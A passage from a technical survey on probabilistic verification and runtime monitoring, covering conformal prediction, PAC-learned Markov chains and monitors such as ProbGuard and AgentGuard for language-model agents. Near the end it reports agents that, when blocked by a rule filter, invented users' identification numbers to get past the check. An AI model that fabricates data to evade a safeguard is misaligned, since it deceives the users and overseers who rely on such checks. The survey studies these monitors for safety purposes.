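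Importance splitting reduces the amount of simulation needed to estimate the probability of a rare failure by dividing the path to failure into stages. For a vehicle that rarely leaves its lane, the stages could be increasing distances from the centre. The simulator starts many runs and saves the state of each one that reaches the first distance. It then starts new runs from the saved states and repeats this for each distance up to the edge of the lane. The estimated probability of failure is the product of the fractions of runs that get through each stage.

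If there are four stages and a tenth of the runs get through each, the total probability of failure is 10⁻⁴. With 1,000 runs per stage, the estimate has a standard error of about 19% of its value under ideal conditions. Ordinary simulation would need about 280,000 complete runs for the same precision, and 4,000 runs would probably produce no failures.

Splitting requires a simulator that can restart from a saved state, and a failure that builds up gradually. It helps little with the four-state agent, which can go from W to U in a single step. Importance sampling suits this case better. If the probability of that step were 0.00002, one could simulate it with probability 0.02 and give each run that takes it a weight of about 1/1,000. But calculating the weights requires the original probabilities, so the method works on a model but not on a system whose probabilities are unknown.

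### Runs without a deadline and open choices

A simulator can decide `F≤10 done` after ten steps, but `F done` has no step limit, so it may be unclear when to stop the run. If an unfamiliar system has alternated between two states for a thousand steps, it may be stuck there forever, or it may have a way out that it has not yet taken.

A known lower bound on the positive transition probabilities limits the chance of missing a transition over many visits to a state. If every possible transition has probability at least 0.01, the chance of not seeing a particular transition out of a state in 459 visits is below 0.01. But checking for unseen transitions requires storing the visited states, so the method loses its advantage of low memory use, and each check uses some of the permitted error probability. Budde and colleagues note that the problem does not arise in most benchmark models because each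 of their runs ends in a single final state.

An expected cost is harder to estimate than a probability if the cost of a run has no upper limit. For example, a run that costs 1,000,000 and has probability 10⁻⁶ adds 1 to the expected cost, but a sample of 18,445 runs has a 98% chance of containing no such run. With a deadline, the highest possible cost per step limits the cost of a run, so the sample can give a sound interval. Budde and colleagues prove that sound intervals are also possible without a deadline for any finite Markov chain with known bounds on its size and probabilities, but they require an impractical number of runs. Their practical method gives only a lower bound, which approaches the true value as the sample grows.

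Sampling also requires a policy. In the earlier MDP with a safe and a risky procedure, the probability of success depends on the policy and ranges from 0.5, the guarantee against an unknown environment, to 1, the best that a controller can do. A simulator that makes every choice with equal probability gives an estimate near 0.76, which matches neither of these values.

One can also sample policies, but 20 states with two actions each allow about a million policies without memory or randomness, so the worst policy found may be far from the worst one that exists. Picking out the worst policy after the experiment also requires more runs, because the estimates for all the sampled policies must be accurate at once. For 1,000 policies, with an error of 0.01 and 95% confidence in all the estimates together, Hoeffding's inequality gives about 53,000 runs per policy.

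### Predicting the outcome of a run in progress

A satisfaction probability of 0.99 is of little help to someone who is in the middle of one of the other 1% of runs. Lindemann, Qin and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification*, therefore combine the observed part of a run with a prediction of the rest. The predictor can be any program, such as a neural network. Their method uses conformal prediction, a statistical technique for putting error bounds on predictions, and works as follows for a vehicle that must keep its distance from obstacles:

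1. Collect 99 independent runs that played no part in training the predictor.
2. At the same moment in each run, predict the remaining path and calculate the robustness of the whole predicted run.
3. Subtract the robustness that the run actually turned out to have. The difference is the run's score.
4. Sort the scores and take the 95th smallest, C.

If C is 0.3 metres and the predicted robustness of a new run is 0.5 metres, the lower bound on its actual robustness is 0.2 metres, and the monitor can treat the run as safe. If the prediction is 0.2 metres, the lower bound is −0.1 metres, and the monitor should raise an alarm.

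In general, with k calibration runs and an error probability δ, C is the score in position ⌈(k + 1)(1 − δ)⌉, where the brackets mean rounding up. If the new run comes from the same distribution as the 99 calibration runs, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, so it is among the lowest 95 with probability at least 0.95. The guarantee holds for any distribution and any predictor, but a poor predictor produces a large C and many alarms. With fewer than 19 calibration runs, the rule gives no finite bound at 95%.

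Lindemann and colleagues also describe an indirect version, which first calculates regions that probably contain the future states and then finds the lowest robustness of any path through them. Both versions can keep the same predictor when the specification changes. The team tested both on an F-16 aircraft and a self-driving car. Every time interval in the formula must have an end, which excludes requirements such as `F done`.

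The 95% is an average over all runs, so the monitor may wrongly treat up to 5% of all runs as safe. If it treats only a tenth of all runs as safe, up to half of those could violate the requirement. The guarantee also averages over possible sets of calibration runs. For a particular set of 99 runs, the actual rate usually lies between about 91% and 98%.

The guarantee may fail if future runs do not resemble the calibration runs, for instance because the vehicle moves to a city with heavier traffic. The monitor can also cause such a change if its alarms make the vehicle brake. *Robust Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification under Distribution Shift* (2023) addresses this problem. One can allow for a change in conditions by assuming a limit on its size. For example, if no event's probability changes by more than 0.03, calibrating at 98% still gives 95% under the new conditions. But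 one cannot check that assumption using the calibration runs.

### From transition counts to a model

The agent's runs also contain information about individual steps. Suppose an operator has recorded about 5,900 runs, with the following counts.

| From | Visits | to W | to C | to D | to U |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| W | 10,000 | 2,800 | 7,000 | 0 | 200 |
| C | 7,000 | 1,330 | 0 | 5,600 | 70 |

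Dividing each count by the number of visits gives the original transition table. Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin of error for each entry. Allowing each of the six positive entries a probability of at most 0.05/6 of being off by more than its margin gives 95% confidence that all six are within their margins. The margin is 0.017 for transitions from W and 0.020 for transitions from C, so the probability of going from W to U is between 0.003 and 0.037, and the probability of going from C to U is between 0 and 0.030.

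These ranges define an interval model like those used for continuous systems. If the operator knows that the agent cannot make any other transitions, the probability of ever reaching U lies between 0.006 and 0.096.

Palasamudram, Svoboda and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Reachability*, use only the lower ends of the ranges, which add up to about 0.95 in each row. The upper bound assigns all of the remaining 0.05 to the target, here U, while the lower bound counts it as never reaching the target. The upper bound rises to 0.140, but it also covers unseen transitions.

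Counting the unsafe runs directly would give a much narrower range from the same data, about 0.028 to 0.064. But the operator can use the learned model to answer other questions, including ones they had not thought of when collecting the data. If the data include every action of an MDP, the model can also give bounds for policies that nobody has run.

### Error bounds for a whole Markov chain

Small errors in a transition table can cause a large error in the answer. In the earlier example, a system stays in its current state with probability 0.999998 and moves to "done" or "unsafe" with probability 0.000001 each. If a learned model gives 0.0000015 for "done" and 0.0000005 for "unsafe", every entry is correct to within a millionth, but the computed probability of ending in "unsafe" falls from 0.5 to 0.25.

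Bazille, Genest and colleagues (2020), in *Global PAC Bounds for Learning Discrete Time Markov Chains*, measure this sensitivity with a quantity called conditioning. Take all the states from which the system can still reach a target, apart from the target itself. From each of them, calculate the probability of leaving this set within ℓ steps, either by reaching the target or by moving to a state from which it is out of reach. The conditioning, Cond, is the lowest of these probabilities. If the true chain and the learned chain allow the same transitions, and the errors in each row add up to at most η, then

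error in the probability of reaching the target < ℓ · η / Cond

The waiting system leaves the set with probability 0.000002 per step. The errors in its row add up to 0.000001, so the bound is 0.5. The actual error is 0.25, so the bound is too large by a factor of only two.

For the agent and the target U, the set contains W and C. From W, the agent leaves the set in one step with probability 0.02, which gives an error bound of 50η. Over two steps, it leaves from W with probability at least 0.59, mostly by passing a check, and the bound is about 3.4η. The number of observations needed grows with the square of the factor in front of η, so looking two steps ahead reduces that number about 220-fold. Looking a few steps ahead does not help with a system that can remain undecided for a long time, and learning an accurate model of such a system takes many more observations.

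Bazille and colleagues use the bound to learn a single chain that is accurate for all CTL path formulas, such as `φ₁ U φ₂`. Their algorithm records each run until a state repeats, updates the transition table, and calculates the conditioning from the learned chain. It repeats these steps until the bound is small enough. The user must know which transitions are possible, but not their probabilities.

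Knowing which transitions are possible matters because a simple count gives a probability of 0 to any transition that did not occur. There is a 0.37 probability that the agent never goes to U in 100 visits to C. The algorithm therefore adds a small number to the count of every possible transition. If it added 1, the estimate for going from C to U after 100 visits without that transition would be 1/103 instead of 0. The algorithm chooses the number so that the error introduced by adding it is at most a tenth of the statistical error.

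Their stopping rule uses a sequential method by Chen, which usually needs fewer observations than Hoeffding's inequality. Budde and colleagues report that Chen's methods appear sound in practice but lack a complete proof, so Hoeffding's inequality would be the more cautious choice.

Learning a chain takes no more data than estimating a single probability when the goal is to find the probability that a system fails before returning to its starting state, provided it always does one or the other. Bazille and colleagues prove that the chain learned by counting transitions then gives exactly the fraction of recorded rounds that ended in failure. For example, if the agent starts from W 100 times and goes directly to U twice, and goes to C 70 times and from there to U once, the learned chain gives 2/100 + (70/100) × (1/70) = 3/100.

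No learning method can achieve the same accuracy for every LTL formula at once. Suppose a coin lands heads with probability 0.5001 and the learned model gives heads probability 0.5. An enormous LTL formula can be true exactly when more than 50.005% of the first billion tosses are heads. Its probability is above 0.999 for the coin and below 0.001 for the model. More data would bring the model's estimate closer to 0.5001, but if any difference remained, a longer formula could again have very different probabilities for the coin and the model.

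### Why general LTL goals cannot be learned with a PAC guarantee

Fixing a single formula in advance does not always make a guarantee possible. In reinforcement learning, an algorithm tries out actions in an unknown MDP and then returns a policy. A PAC guarantee requires that, after N samples, the policy's probability of satisfying the formula be within ε of the best possible, with probability at least 1 − δ. N may depend on ε, δ, the formula and the numbers of states and actions, but not on the unknown transition probabilities. Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021), in *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives*, prove that such a guarantee is possible only for formulas whose truth can always be decided from a fixed number of initial steps.

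Their proof uses two MDPs that are identical except that the two actions are swapped. In both, the system starts in a waiting state, and the requirement is to reach the goal eventually. In the first MDP, action 1 leads to the goal with probability p, and action 2 leads to a dead end with probability p. Either action otherwise leaves the system waiting.

Always taking the right action reaches the goal with probability 1, however small p is, because the system can keep trying. Always taking the wrong action reaches it with probability 0. Until the system leaves the waiting state for the first time, however, both MDPs produce the same data. The rest of the proof has three steps:

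1. The probability of N samples without such a move is at least (1 − p)ᴺ.
2. If there has been no such move, the algorithm has to return a policy without knowing which MDP it is in. No policy is close to the best in both, so in at least one of them the algorithm fails with probability at least ½.
3. In that MDP, the total probability of failure is at least ½(1 − p)ᴺ. For this to be at most δ, N must be at least ln(2δ)/ln(1 − p).

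With δ = 0.05, N must be at least 230 if p is 0.01, about 23,000 if p is 0.0001, and about 2.3 million if p is one in a million. Since p can be arbitrarily small, no fixed N is enough for every MDP. The proof holds even if the algorithm can sample any action in any state, which a real robot could not do.

To extend the result to other formulas, Yang and colleagues look for a pattern of labels that can repeat any number of times without settling whether the formula is met. They put this pattern in the waiting state and label the other states so that a run meets the formula exactly when it reaches the goal. They also tested existing learning algorithms with p from 0.1 down to 0.001. The smaller p was, the more samples the algorithms needed to find a good policy reliably, as expected from the proof.

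*A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning* (Alur, Bansal and colleagues, 2021) independently proves a similar result for safety. Suppose an agent can keep using tool A or switch permanently to tool B, and one of the tools causes an unsafe act with probability 10⁻⁹ at each use, while the other never does. `G ¬unsafe` has probability 1 if the agent always uses the faultless tool and 0 if it always uses the faulty one. After a million trials of each tool, the operator would almost certainly have seen no difference between them.

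A difference of 10⁻⁹ in one transition probability can change a satisfaction probability from 0 to 1. This can happen even in a fixed Markov chain, which has no actions to choose. Data from a finite number of steps cannot distinguish a chain that never fails from one that fails so rarely that no failure has occurred yet.

### Ways around the result

The proof requires that p can be arbitrarily small. If the operator knows a positive lower bound on the probability of every possible transition, the algorithm can try each action often enough to discover every transition with high probability. With a lower bound of 0.01, trying an action 299 times reveals any particular one of its transitions with 95% confidence. This works for a protocol that draws its random numbers from a known range, because its designer knows the bound. It is hard to see how anyone could establish such a bound for an agent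 that reads arbitrary documents.

Palasamudram and colleagues try ever smaller bounds instead. In stage k, their algorithm assumes that every positive transition probability is at least 1/2ᵏ, and aims for an error of at most 1/2ᵏ with a failure probability of at most 1/2ᵏ. If the smallest probability is 0.001, the assumption is correct from stage 10 onwards, and the failure probabilities of those stages add up to at most 1/2⁹, or about 0.002. Because the failure probabilities of all stages have a finite sum, with probability 1 only finitely many stages fail. Once the permitted error is smaller than the gap between the best policies and the next best, every successful stage returns an optimal policy.

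With probability 1, the algorithm therefore returns only optimal policies from some stage onwards. But an operator who doesn't know the smallest probability cannot tell whether the algorithm has reached that stage, so the guarantee is useful for comparing algorithms but not for deciding when the agent is ready for use.

Other algorithms require information about how quickly a policy achieves its goal. *A PAC Learning Algorithm for LTL and Omega-regular Objectives in MDPs* (2023) uses the ε-recurrence time, which measures how fast a policy converges to satisfying the requirement in the limit. *PAC Learning in Turn-Based Stochastic Games with Reachability Objectives* (2026) uses the expected conditional distance, the average number of steps to the goal on runs that reach it, and shows that, given this average, learning with a deadline is enough. For the always-working agent, the average is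 2.93 steps. At most 1% of its successful runs can take more than 100 times the average, so replacing `F done` with a deadline of 293 steps lowers the probability by at most 0.01.

Even with such knowledge, learning can be slow. *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning for Constrained Recurrence Objectives* (2025) constructs hard cases for the requirement to visit a target infinitely often. In each, one obvious action succeeds with probability ½, but succeeding with probability 1 requires finding the right action among many that look alike. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) states that providing guarantees for learning LTL goals with continuous states and actions is an open problem.

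Discounting changes the objective. If reaching the goal at step k earns γᵏ, with γ below 1, very late successes hardly count, and small errors in the transition probabilities change the expected reward only slightly. Algorithms with PAC guarantees exist for such rewards. But the policy with the highest expected reward may not be the one most likely to meet the original requirement. Suppose one policy always reaches the goal after 100 steps, and another reaches it after one step with probability 0.5 and otherwise never. With γ = 0.99, they earn 0.37 and 0.50 on average, so the less reliable policy has the higher reward. With γ = 0.999, they earn 0.90 and 0.50, so the reliable policy does. Alur and colleagues note that, in known translations from LTL to discounted rewards, a γ close enough to 1 always gives the right policy, but how close it must be depends on the unknown probabilities.

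A deadline also changes the goal, but the operator can state that change openly. Over 1,000 uses, the faulty tool causes an unsafe act with a probability of only about one in a million, so an algorithm that picks it by mistake loses almost nothing. The deadline has to match how long the agent will be in use. If a fault occurs with probability one in a million at each step, it is negligible in a ten-step test, but an agent that runs for a million steps will encounter it with probability 0.63.

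## Experiments with language models and language-model agents

A language model produces text one token at a time, where a token is a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. It calculates a probability for every possible next token given the text so far, and a program draws one using those probabilities. If each state is the entire text so far, this process is a Markov chain, and nobody has to estimate its transition probabilities because the model calculates them.

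An agent built on a language model is harder to describe because it also acts on files, websites or household appliances, whose responses have no known probabilities. Researchers have either put the language model in a small simulated world where the probabilities are known, or learned a Markov model from records of what an agent did.

### Text generation as a Markov chain

With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, a text has about 3 × 10²² possible five-token continuations, too many to list. *Bounded PCTL Model Checking of Large Language Model Outputs* (Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb, 2025) presents LLMCHECKER, a tool that builds only the most probable part of the Markov chain of continuations. The user chooses a starting text, the number of tokens to generate, and two limits, α and k. At each step, the tool keeps the most likely next tokens until their probabilities add up to at least α or it has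 kept k tokens. The remaining probability goes to a final state that represents all other continuations.

A scoring function assigns each text an integer that represents, for example, its sentiment or whether its wording leans male or female. PCTL formulas can refer to this score, and Storm calculates the probability that each formula holds.

The method works best if a few tokens have most of the probability. On 153 test prompts, the three most likely tokens had an average combined probability of over 90% for the Gemma models, while Llama 2 needed more tokens to reach the same total. The table gives some of the main results. The last column shows how much probability the tool may have left unexamined, assuming that it always reached α before k tokens.

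| Starting text | Event | Language model | α | k | Tokens | Result | Unexamined, up to |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The player won because" | wording leans male | Mistral 7B | 0.8 | 15 | 5 | 0.0365 | 0.67 |
| the same | wording leans female | Mistral 7B | 0.8 | 15 | 5 | 0.0030 | 0.67 |
| "Lolita, light of my life," | text closely matches the novel | Gemma 7B | 0.9 | 5 | 5 | 0.33 | 0.41 |
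| the same | the same | Gemma 2B | 0.9 | 5 | 5 | 0.06 | 0.41 |
| "Our story" | text stays easy to read | Gemma 2B | 0.6 | 3 | 10 | 0.0158 | 0.99 |
| the same | the same | Llama 2 7B | 0.6 | 3 | 10 | 0.0000 | 0.99 |

### What the cut leaves out

Gross and colleagues describe these results as exact, but they are exact only for the reduced chain. The language model's omitted probability accumulates with each token. If α is 0.9, each step may discard a tenth of the remaining probability, so after ten tokens the tool may have kept only 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 35% of the total. If k tokens are not enough to reach α, it discards even more.

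When the formula requires that something eventually happens, the tool's result is a lower bound because it excludes continuations in the final state. Adding the unexamined probability gives an upper bound. The probability of closely matching the novel is therefore between 0.33 and 0.74 for Gemma 7B and between 0.06 and 0.47 for Gemma 2B. These ranges overlap, so the results do not prove Gross and colleagues' conclusion that the larger model is more likely to reproduce the text.

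The cut can also distort a comparison by removing the less common outcome. Suppose the next token is "they" with probability 0.50, "he" with probability 0.32 and "she" with probability 0.10. With α = 0.8, the tool keeps "they" and "he" and drops "she", so it would compute a probability of 0 for "she" instead of the correct 0.10.

The readability results are the least informative. Their low values suggest that the final state counts as a failure. If so, no result can exceed the probability mass the tool kept, which may be as little as 0.006 with α = 0.6 and ten tokens. The difference between 0.0158 and 0.0000 could therefore mean that Gemma writes more readable text, or only that its probability is concentrated on fewer tokens.

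The cut can matter less for very short texts. In a test with Gemma 2B and two tokens, raising k from 9 to 32,000 while keeping α at 0.9 increased the number of states from 499 to 9,637, but the probability of male-leaning wording rose only from 0.004 to 0.005. Longer texts need a much higher α, about 0.9995 at every step to keep 95% of the probability over 100 tokens.

Even for five tokens, building the chain for Mistral and checking the formula about male-leaning wording took over 13 hours. By Hoeffding's inequality, 18,445 sampled continuations would be enough to estimate the same probability to within 0.01 with 95% confidence, without excluding any continuations. LLMCHECKER is better for rare events because its lower bound has no sampling error and can be as small as 0.0001.

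Each result also applies to only one starting text. Gross and colleagues replaced "player" with synonyms and found that "athlete" and "champ" led to male-leaning wording much more often than "contestant" and "jock" did.

### A language model as the policy

In the earlier work by Gross and Spieker, a neural network chose the actions in an environment with finitely many states. Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb (2025), in *Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models*, use a language model instead. They start from an MDP with known transition probabilities and build a Markov chain as follows:

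1. The tool describes the current state in a prompt, together with the rules and the goal, and asks for an action.
2. A parser looks for a valid action in the answer. If there is none, the tool can use a default action.
3. The tool adds every state that this action can lead to, and repeats the first two steps for each new one.
4. When no new states appear, Storm calculates the probability of the requirement.

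The researchers tested five small language models on three tasks and compared them with policies trained by reinforcement learning. They fixed the random seed so that the same prompt always got the same answer. The table gives the probability of failure.

| Policy | Taxi runs out of fuel | Walker falls through the ice | Trader goes bankrupt |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 1.5B | 0 | 0.98 | no result within 5 hours |
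| Llama 3.2 3B | 1 | 0.97 | 0.15 |
| Gemma 3n E4B | 1 | 0.96 | 0 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0 | 0.96 | 0 |
| Mistral 7B | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Reinforcement learning | 0 | 0.18 | 0 |

In the second task, a walker crosses a frozen lake of 4 × 4 squares, four of which are holes. It moves in the chosen direction about a third of the time and otherwise slips to one side. Like the waiting agent, Mistral's walker satisfies the safety requirement perfectly without doing its task. This makes Mistral appear to do best, but its chain has only four states and the goal is six moves from the start, so the walker can never reach it. These four states and their ten transitions are what one would get if Mistral always answered "up", which would keep the walker pushing against the upper edge of the lake and sliding left and right along the top row forever.

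Measuring bankruptcy has the same weakness, since a trader who never buys anything cannot lose money. In the taxi task, the prompt gave the model only the position and fuel level and asked it to reach the petrol station, whereas the reinforcement learning policy was trained to carry passengers. DeepSeek-R1's perfect score also depended partly on the parser, because two of its answers contained no valid action.

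Gross and colleagues say they aimed to show that such checks are possible, not to find good prompts. The results are weak evidence about larger models, but they do show that getting the language model's answers can take far longer than the model checking. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning before it answers, took more than four hours for the 17 states of the frozen lake.

### Fixed seeds and missing memory

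Fixing the seed changes what the probability means. Suppose a language model would answer "left" 60% of the time and "right" 40% of the time in some state. With a fixed seed, it always gives the same one of these answers, so the chain contains only that action. Another seed could produce a different chain with a different risk. To check the random policy, the tool would need the probability of each answer, which Ollama, the program that ran the language models, did not provide.

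The method also requires a memoryless policy. Every prompt describes only the present state, so the language model's choice cannot depend on whether it has already tried the same move five times. Most language-model agents keep a record of earlier steps in their prompts. One could add this record to the state, but the number of prompts would grow quickly. On the frozen lake, each move has up to three outcomes, so ten moves can produce up to 3¹⁰, or about 59,000, different records, each of which would need its own answer from the language model.

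### Learning a model while the agent works

Outside a simulated world, an MDP may not be available in advance, so *AgentGuard* (Koohestani, 2025) learns one while the agent is running. A developer defines the states and actions, and a small piece of code records every transition. AgentGuard estimates the transition probabilities from these records, updates the MDP, and regularly passes it to Storm. If a result from Storm crosses a chosen threshold, AgentGuard can alert a person or trigger an automatic response.

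Koohestani's example is RepairAgent, a language-model agent that fixes software bugs using 14 tools. Its states include "understand the bug", "collect information", "try to fix the bug", and final states for success and failure. Its actions are the tools it can call. AgentGuard can then calculate the highest probability of a successful fix and the lowest expected number of steps.

These two numbers describe the best policy in the learned MDP, and the agent may follow a different policy. In the example, after forming a hypothesis, the agent searches the code with probability 0.75 and looks for similar function calls with probability 0.25. Suppose searching the code leads to a fix with probability 0.8 and looking for similar calls with probability 0.4. The best policy always searches the code and succeeds with probability 0.8, but the agent succeeds with probability 0.75 × 0.8 + 0.25 × 0.4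 = 0.7.

The difference matters more for detecting loops. Koohestani suggests that a very high expected number of steps indicates a loop. But the minimum expected number assumes that the policy leaves the loop as soon as it can, so it can be small even when the agent keeps looping. To predict what the agent will do, the model must include how often the agent chooses each tool, which turns the MDP into a Markov chain.

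Koohestani presents AgentGuard as a proof of concept and gives no measurements of its effect on safety. Developers have to define the states by hand, and rechecking the whole model after each update could become slow for complex agents.

### How ProbGuard predicts unsafe behaviour

*ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2026) learns a Markov chain from recorded runs before the agent goes into use. The chain includes the agent's own choices, so its probabilities predict what the agent will do. Wang and colleagues tested their monitor in simulation on a household agent and a self-driving car.

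One example is a household agent that must not leave the kitchen for more than ten minutes while the stove is on. Three true-or-false statements describe the situation: the stove is on, the agent is in the kitchen, and the agent has been away for at least ten minutes. Each combination of true and false values is a state, so the chain has at most eight states, however detailed the simulated house is. A developer also rules out impossible transitions.

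ProbGuard calculates the transition probabilities from counts. In the example, of the 184 times the agent was in the kitchen with the stove off, it turned the stove on next 31 times, which gives a probability of about 0.17. ProbGuard can also add 1 to the count of every possible transition, a correction similar to the one Bazille and colleagues use.

This correction can have a large effect when there are few records. Suppose the agent has visited a state 30 times, and four next states are possible, one of them unsafe. If the agent has never gone from there to the unsafe state, the correction still gives that transition a probability of 1/34, or about 0.03. A run that passes through this state four times then has a predicted risk of about 0.11, even though no recorded run was unsafe.

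While the agent works, the monitor finds its current state and looks up the probability of `G ¬unsafe` from there. The monitor intervenes if this probability is below a threshold θ, so a higher θ makes it stricter. With θ = 0.9, for example, it intervenes when the predicted risk is above 0.1. Calculating all the probabilities in advance keeps the delay below 50 milliseconds for up to 32 states.

ProbGuard can intervene in two ways. In "stop" mode, it ends the run. In "reflect" mode, it adds a warning to the agent's prompt that includes the safety rule, the current state and the predicted risk, and the agent can then change its plan. In the stove example, the agent might turn off the stove before leaving the kitchen.

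### Results for the household agent

The household agent used the language model GPT-4o-mini. Wang and colleagues learned a chain for each task from 30 recorded runs of that task. Without a monitor, 40.63% of runs were unsafe and 59.38% completed the task. These figures add up to 100% apart from rounding, so it seems that every run was either unsafe or completed the task.

Even a monitor that made no predictions could reduce unsafe behaviour by stopping some runs at random before they began. If it stopped half of them, both percentages would fall by half. The last column of the table shows how many tasks the agent would complete if random stopping reduced unsafe behaviour as much as ProbGuard does.

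| Monitor | Unsafe (%) | Completed (%) | Completed with random stopping (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 40.63 | 59.38 | 59.4 |
| stop, θ = 0.3 | 29.17 | 48.96 | 42.6 |
| stop, θ = 0.5 | 21.35 | 41.14 | 31.2 |
| stop, θ = 0.7 | 5.20 | 20.31 | 7.6 |
| stop, θ = 0.9 | 2.60 | 10.42 | 3.8 |
| reflect, θ = 0.9 | 14.07 | 47.74 | 20.6 |

ProbGuard does better than random stopping at every threshold, so its predictions contain useful information. The strictest stop mode reduces unsafe behaviour by 93.60% relative to the agent without a monitor, but the agent then completes only about one task in ten.

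Reflect mode gives a better balance between safety and task completion. It reduces unsafe behaviour by 65.37%, while the agent's completion rate falls from 59.38% to 47.74%, which is 80.4% of the original rate. Dantas and colleagues, in their review of language-model agents, mistakenly give 80.4% as the completion rate itself.

ProbGuard's predictions become less reliable after it issues a warning, because it learns its chain from runs without warnings and a warning is meant to change what the agent does next. The agent may then be safer than the chain predicts, or it may respond in a way that never occurred in the recorded runs. The experiment shows that warnings helped overall, but it does not test whether the predicted probabilities are still correct after a warning.

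### Results for the driving system

The driving tests used Apollo, a system that combines neural networks with hand-written rules and contains no language model, so they test the monitoring method but not its use on language-model agents. Wang and colleagues again recorded 30 runs for each scenario. Most of the requirements had deadlines, such as stopping within ten seconds when there is a yellow light and a stop line ahead. ProbGuard handles these with a countdown automaton like the one described earlier.

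The monitor gave a warning before the violation in all seven scenarios. The table shows how early the warnings came on average in each scenario, and how often the monitor raised an alarm on safe runs.

| θ | Shortest warning | Median | Longest warning | False alarms on safe runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.01 s | 6.22 s | 15.84 s | 0% |
| 0.5 | 0.01 s | 9.33 s | 23.02 s | 75% |
| 0.7 | 0.77 s | 15.84 s | 38.66 s | 100% |

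The longest warning, 38.66 seconds, comes from a setting that raised an alarm on every safe run. An alarm that always sounded at the start of a run would warn even earlier, with the same false-alarm rate. The results for θ = 0.3 are more useful, but in three of the seven scenarios the warning came less than a second before the violation. The safe runs came from six scenarios, and even six independent runs without a false alarm would show only that the false-alarm rate is below 39%, with 95% confidence.

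Wang and colleagues compared ProbGuard with REDriver, which raises an alarm when the robustness of a requirement falls below a chosen margin. REDriver often gave little or no warning at its less sensitive settings. At its most sensitive setting, it warned earlier than ProbGuard with θ = 0.3 in three of the seven scenarios, later in two, and at the same time in two. A fair comparison would also need REDriver's false-alarm rate at that setting.

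### Thirty runs

Thirty runs are enough to build a chain but too few to guarantee that its predictions are accurate. Wang and colleagues use the results of Bazille and colleagues to calculate how many runs a PAC guarantee would need for an error of at most 0.1 with 95% confidence. The driving scenarios would need 185 to 1,016 runs for a guarantee that covers only the property the monitor checks. The household tasks would need 530 to about 100,000 runs for a guarantee that covers a wider range of properties.

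Wang and colleagues acknowledge that 30 runs are well below these numbers and say they aimed to test whether the monitor is useful with little data. If one estimated the risk by counting the unsafe runs among 30, Hoeffding's inequality would allow an error of about 0.25. With θ = 0.9, the monitor has to tell whether the risk is above or below 0.1, so even an error of 0.1 would be large.

A broader guarantee is not always possible. In the driving system, the car stays in the same state for more than 99.9% of steps, and the probability of moving to another state can be below 0.00001. As in the earlier waiting system, tiny errors in these probabilities can cause large errors in the final result. Wang and colleagues therefore do not add 1 to the counts for the driving system and accept the narrower guarantee. They also note that a PAC guarantee covers only errors from having too few runs. If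 the chosen statements leave out something important about the agent's history, more runs will not correct the predictions.

### How strong the evidence is

Dantas and colleagues searched six databases in May 2026 and included 38 studies on specifying, checking and enforcing requirements for language-model agents. They classify only one of these, ProbGuard, as probabilistic. They also graded the certainty of nine main claims from the studies, rating two "moderate" and seven "very low". A "very low" grade means that further research is likely to produce substantially different figures.

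The claim about ProbGuard's early warnings is among the seven because it comes from one study with two simulated applications. The two "moderate" claims are that none of 16 agents scored above 60% on a safety benchmark, and that language models usually produce grammatically correct temporal-logic formulas, though these may have the wrong meaning. Neither claim concerns the probability that an agent meets a requirement.

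Even these grades may be too high. The grading system normally starts observational studies at "low", but Dantas and colleagues started every claim at "high" because they consider benchmark tests closer to controlled studies. They say readers who prefer the usual starting point should lower each grade by one level.

The selection of studies is also uncertain. One person made the original selection. When the team repeated the search in September 2026, it returned only 13 of the 38 studies, along with 11 relevant papers that the review had missed, including AgentGuard. Three authors agreed closely on which of the new results to include, but their agreement does not show that the search finds most of the relevant work.

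### The cost of blocking unsafe actions

Suppose a filter for unsafe actions blocks 94% of the four-state agent's steps into U and sends the agent back to W instead. The probability that the agent ever does something unsafe falls from 0.046 to about 0.003, and the probability that it finishes the task rises from 0.954 to 0.997.

This calculation assumes that a blocked agent behaves as if nothing had happened. If the agent instead keeps trying unsafe actions indefinitely after its first blocked step, each attempt gets through with probability 0.06, so one eventually succeeds with probability 1. The risk is then 0.046, the same as without the filter. If the agent gives up after ten further attempts, at least one of them gets through with probability 0.46.

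*The Verifier Tax* describes behaviour that resembles this second case. Dantas and colleagues tested two language models, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4-9B, on τ-Bench, a benchmark in which agents carry out transactions for users under written rules. The filter blocked up to 94% of actions that broke the rules, but in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both correctly and safely. An agent blocked by a check often invented a user's identification number to get past it. The filter blocked many of these attempts too, but the agent kept inventing new numbers and never finished the task.

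These two percentages show that the share of blocked actions is a poor measure of whether an agent can do its job safely. They do not show how much harm the filter did, because an agent that rarely completes a task correctly will have a low safe success rate with or without a filter. Measuring that harm requires a comparison with the same agent running without the filter.

Dantas and colleagues hypothesize that the repeated attempts occur because a language model may have seen few training examples of what to do after a refusal. Each block could then put the model in a less familiar situation and make further mistakes more likely. None of the 38 studies tests this hypothesis.

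They also suggest that probabilistic monitors avoid the problem by giving warnings instead of blocking actions. ProbGuard's results only partly support this. The agent completed far more tasks in reflect mode than in stop mode at the same threshold, but still about a fifth fewer than without a monitor. No study in the review compares warnings with blocking on the two language models and the tasks used in *The Verifier Tax*.

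Another option is to replace an unsafe action with a safe one. Agent-C, one of the systems in the review, checks temporal rules while the language model is writing a tool call and makes it produce a call that follows them. In tests on retail and airline tasks, this raised GPT-5's compliance from 83.7% to 100%, and its task success rose from 66.1% to 70.6%. Dantas and colleagues give "very low" certainty to the claim that such systems achieve full compliance. Still, the result shows that enforcing a rule need not reduce the number of tasks an agent completes, provided the system can find an allowed action that serves the task.

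## How well the model and the specification fit the world

A system such as Agent-C can enforce its rules perfectly and still permit harm that the rules do not cover. The results of the other methods also depend on how well the model fits the world and how well the formula expresses what people want. Sampling runs of the real system requires no model, but the results still depend on the formula and on the conditions during those runs.

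### Missing states

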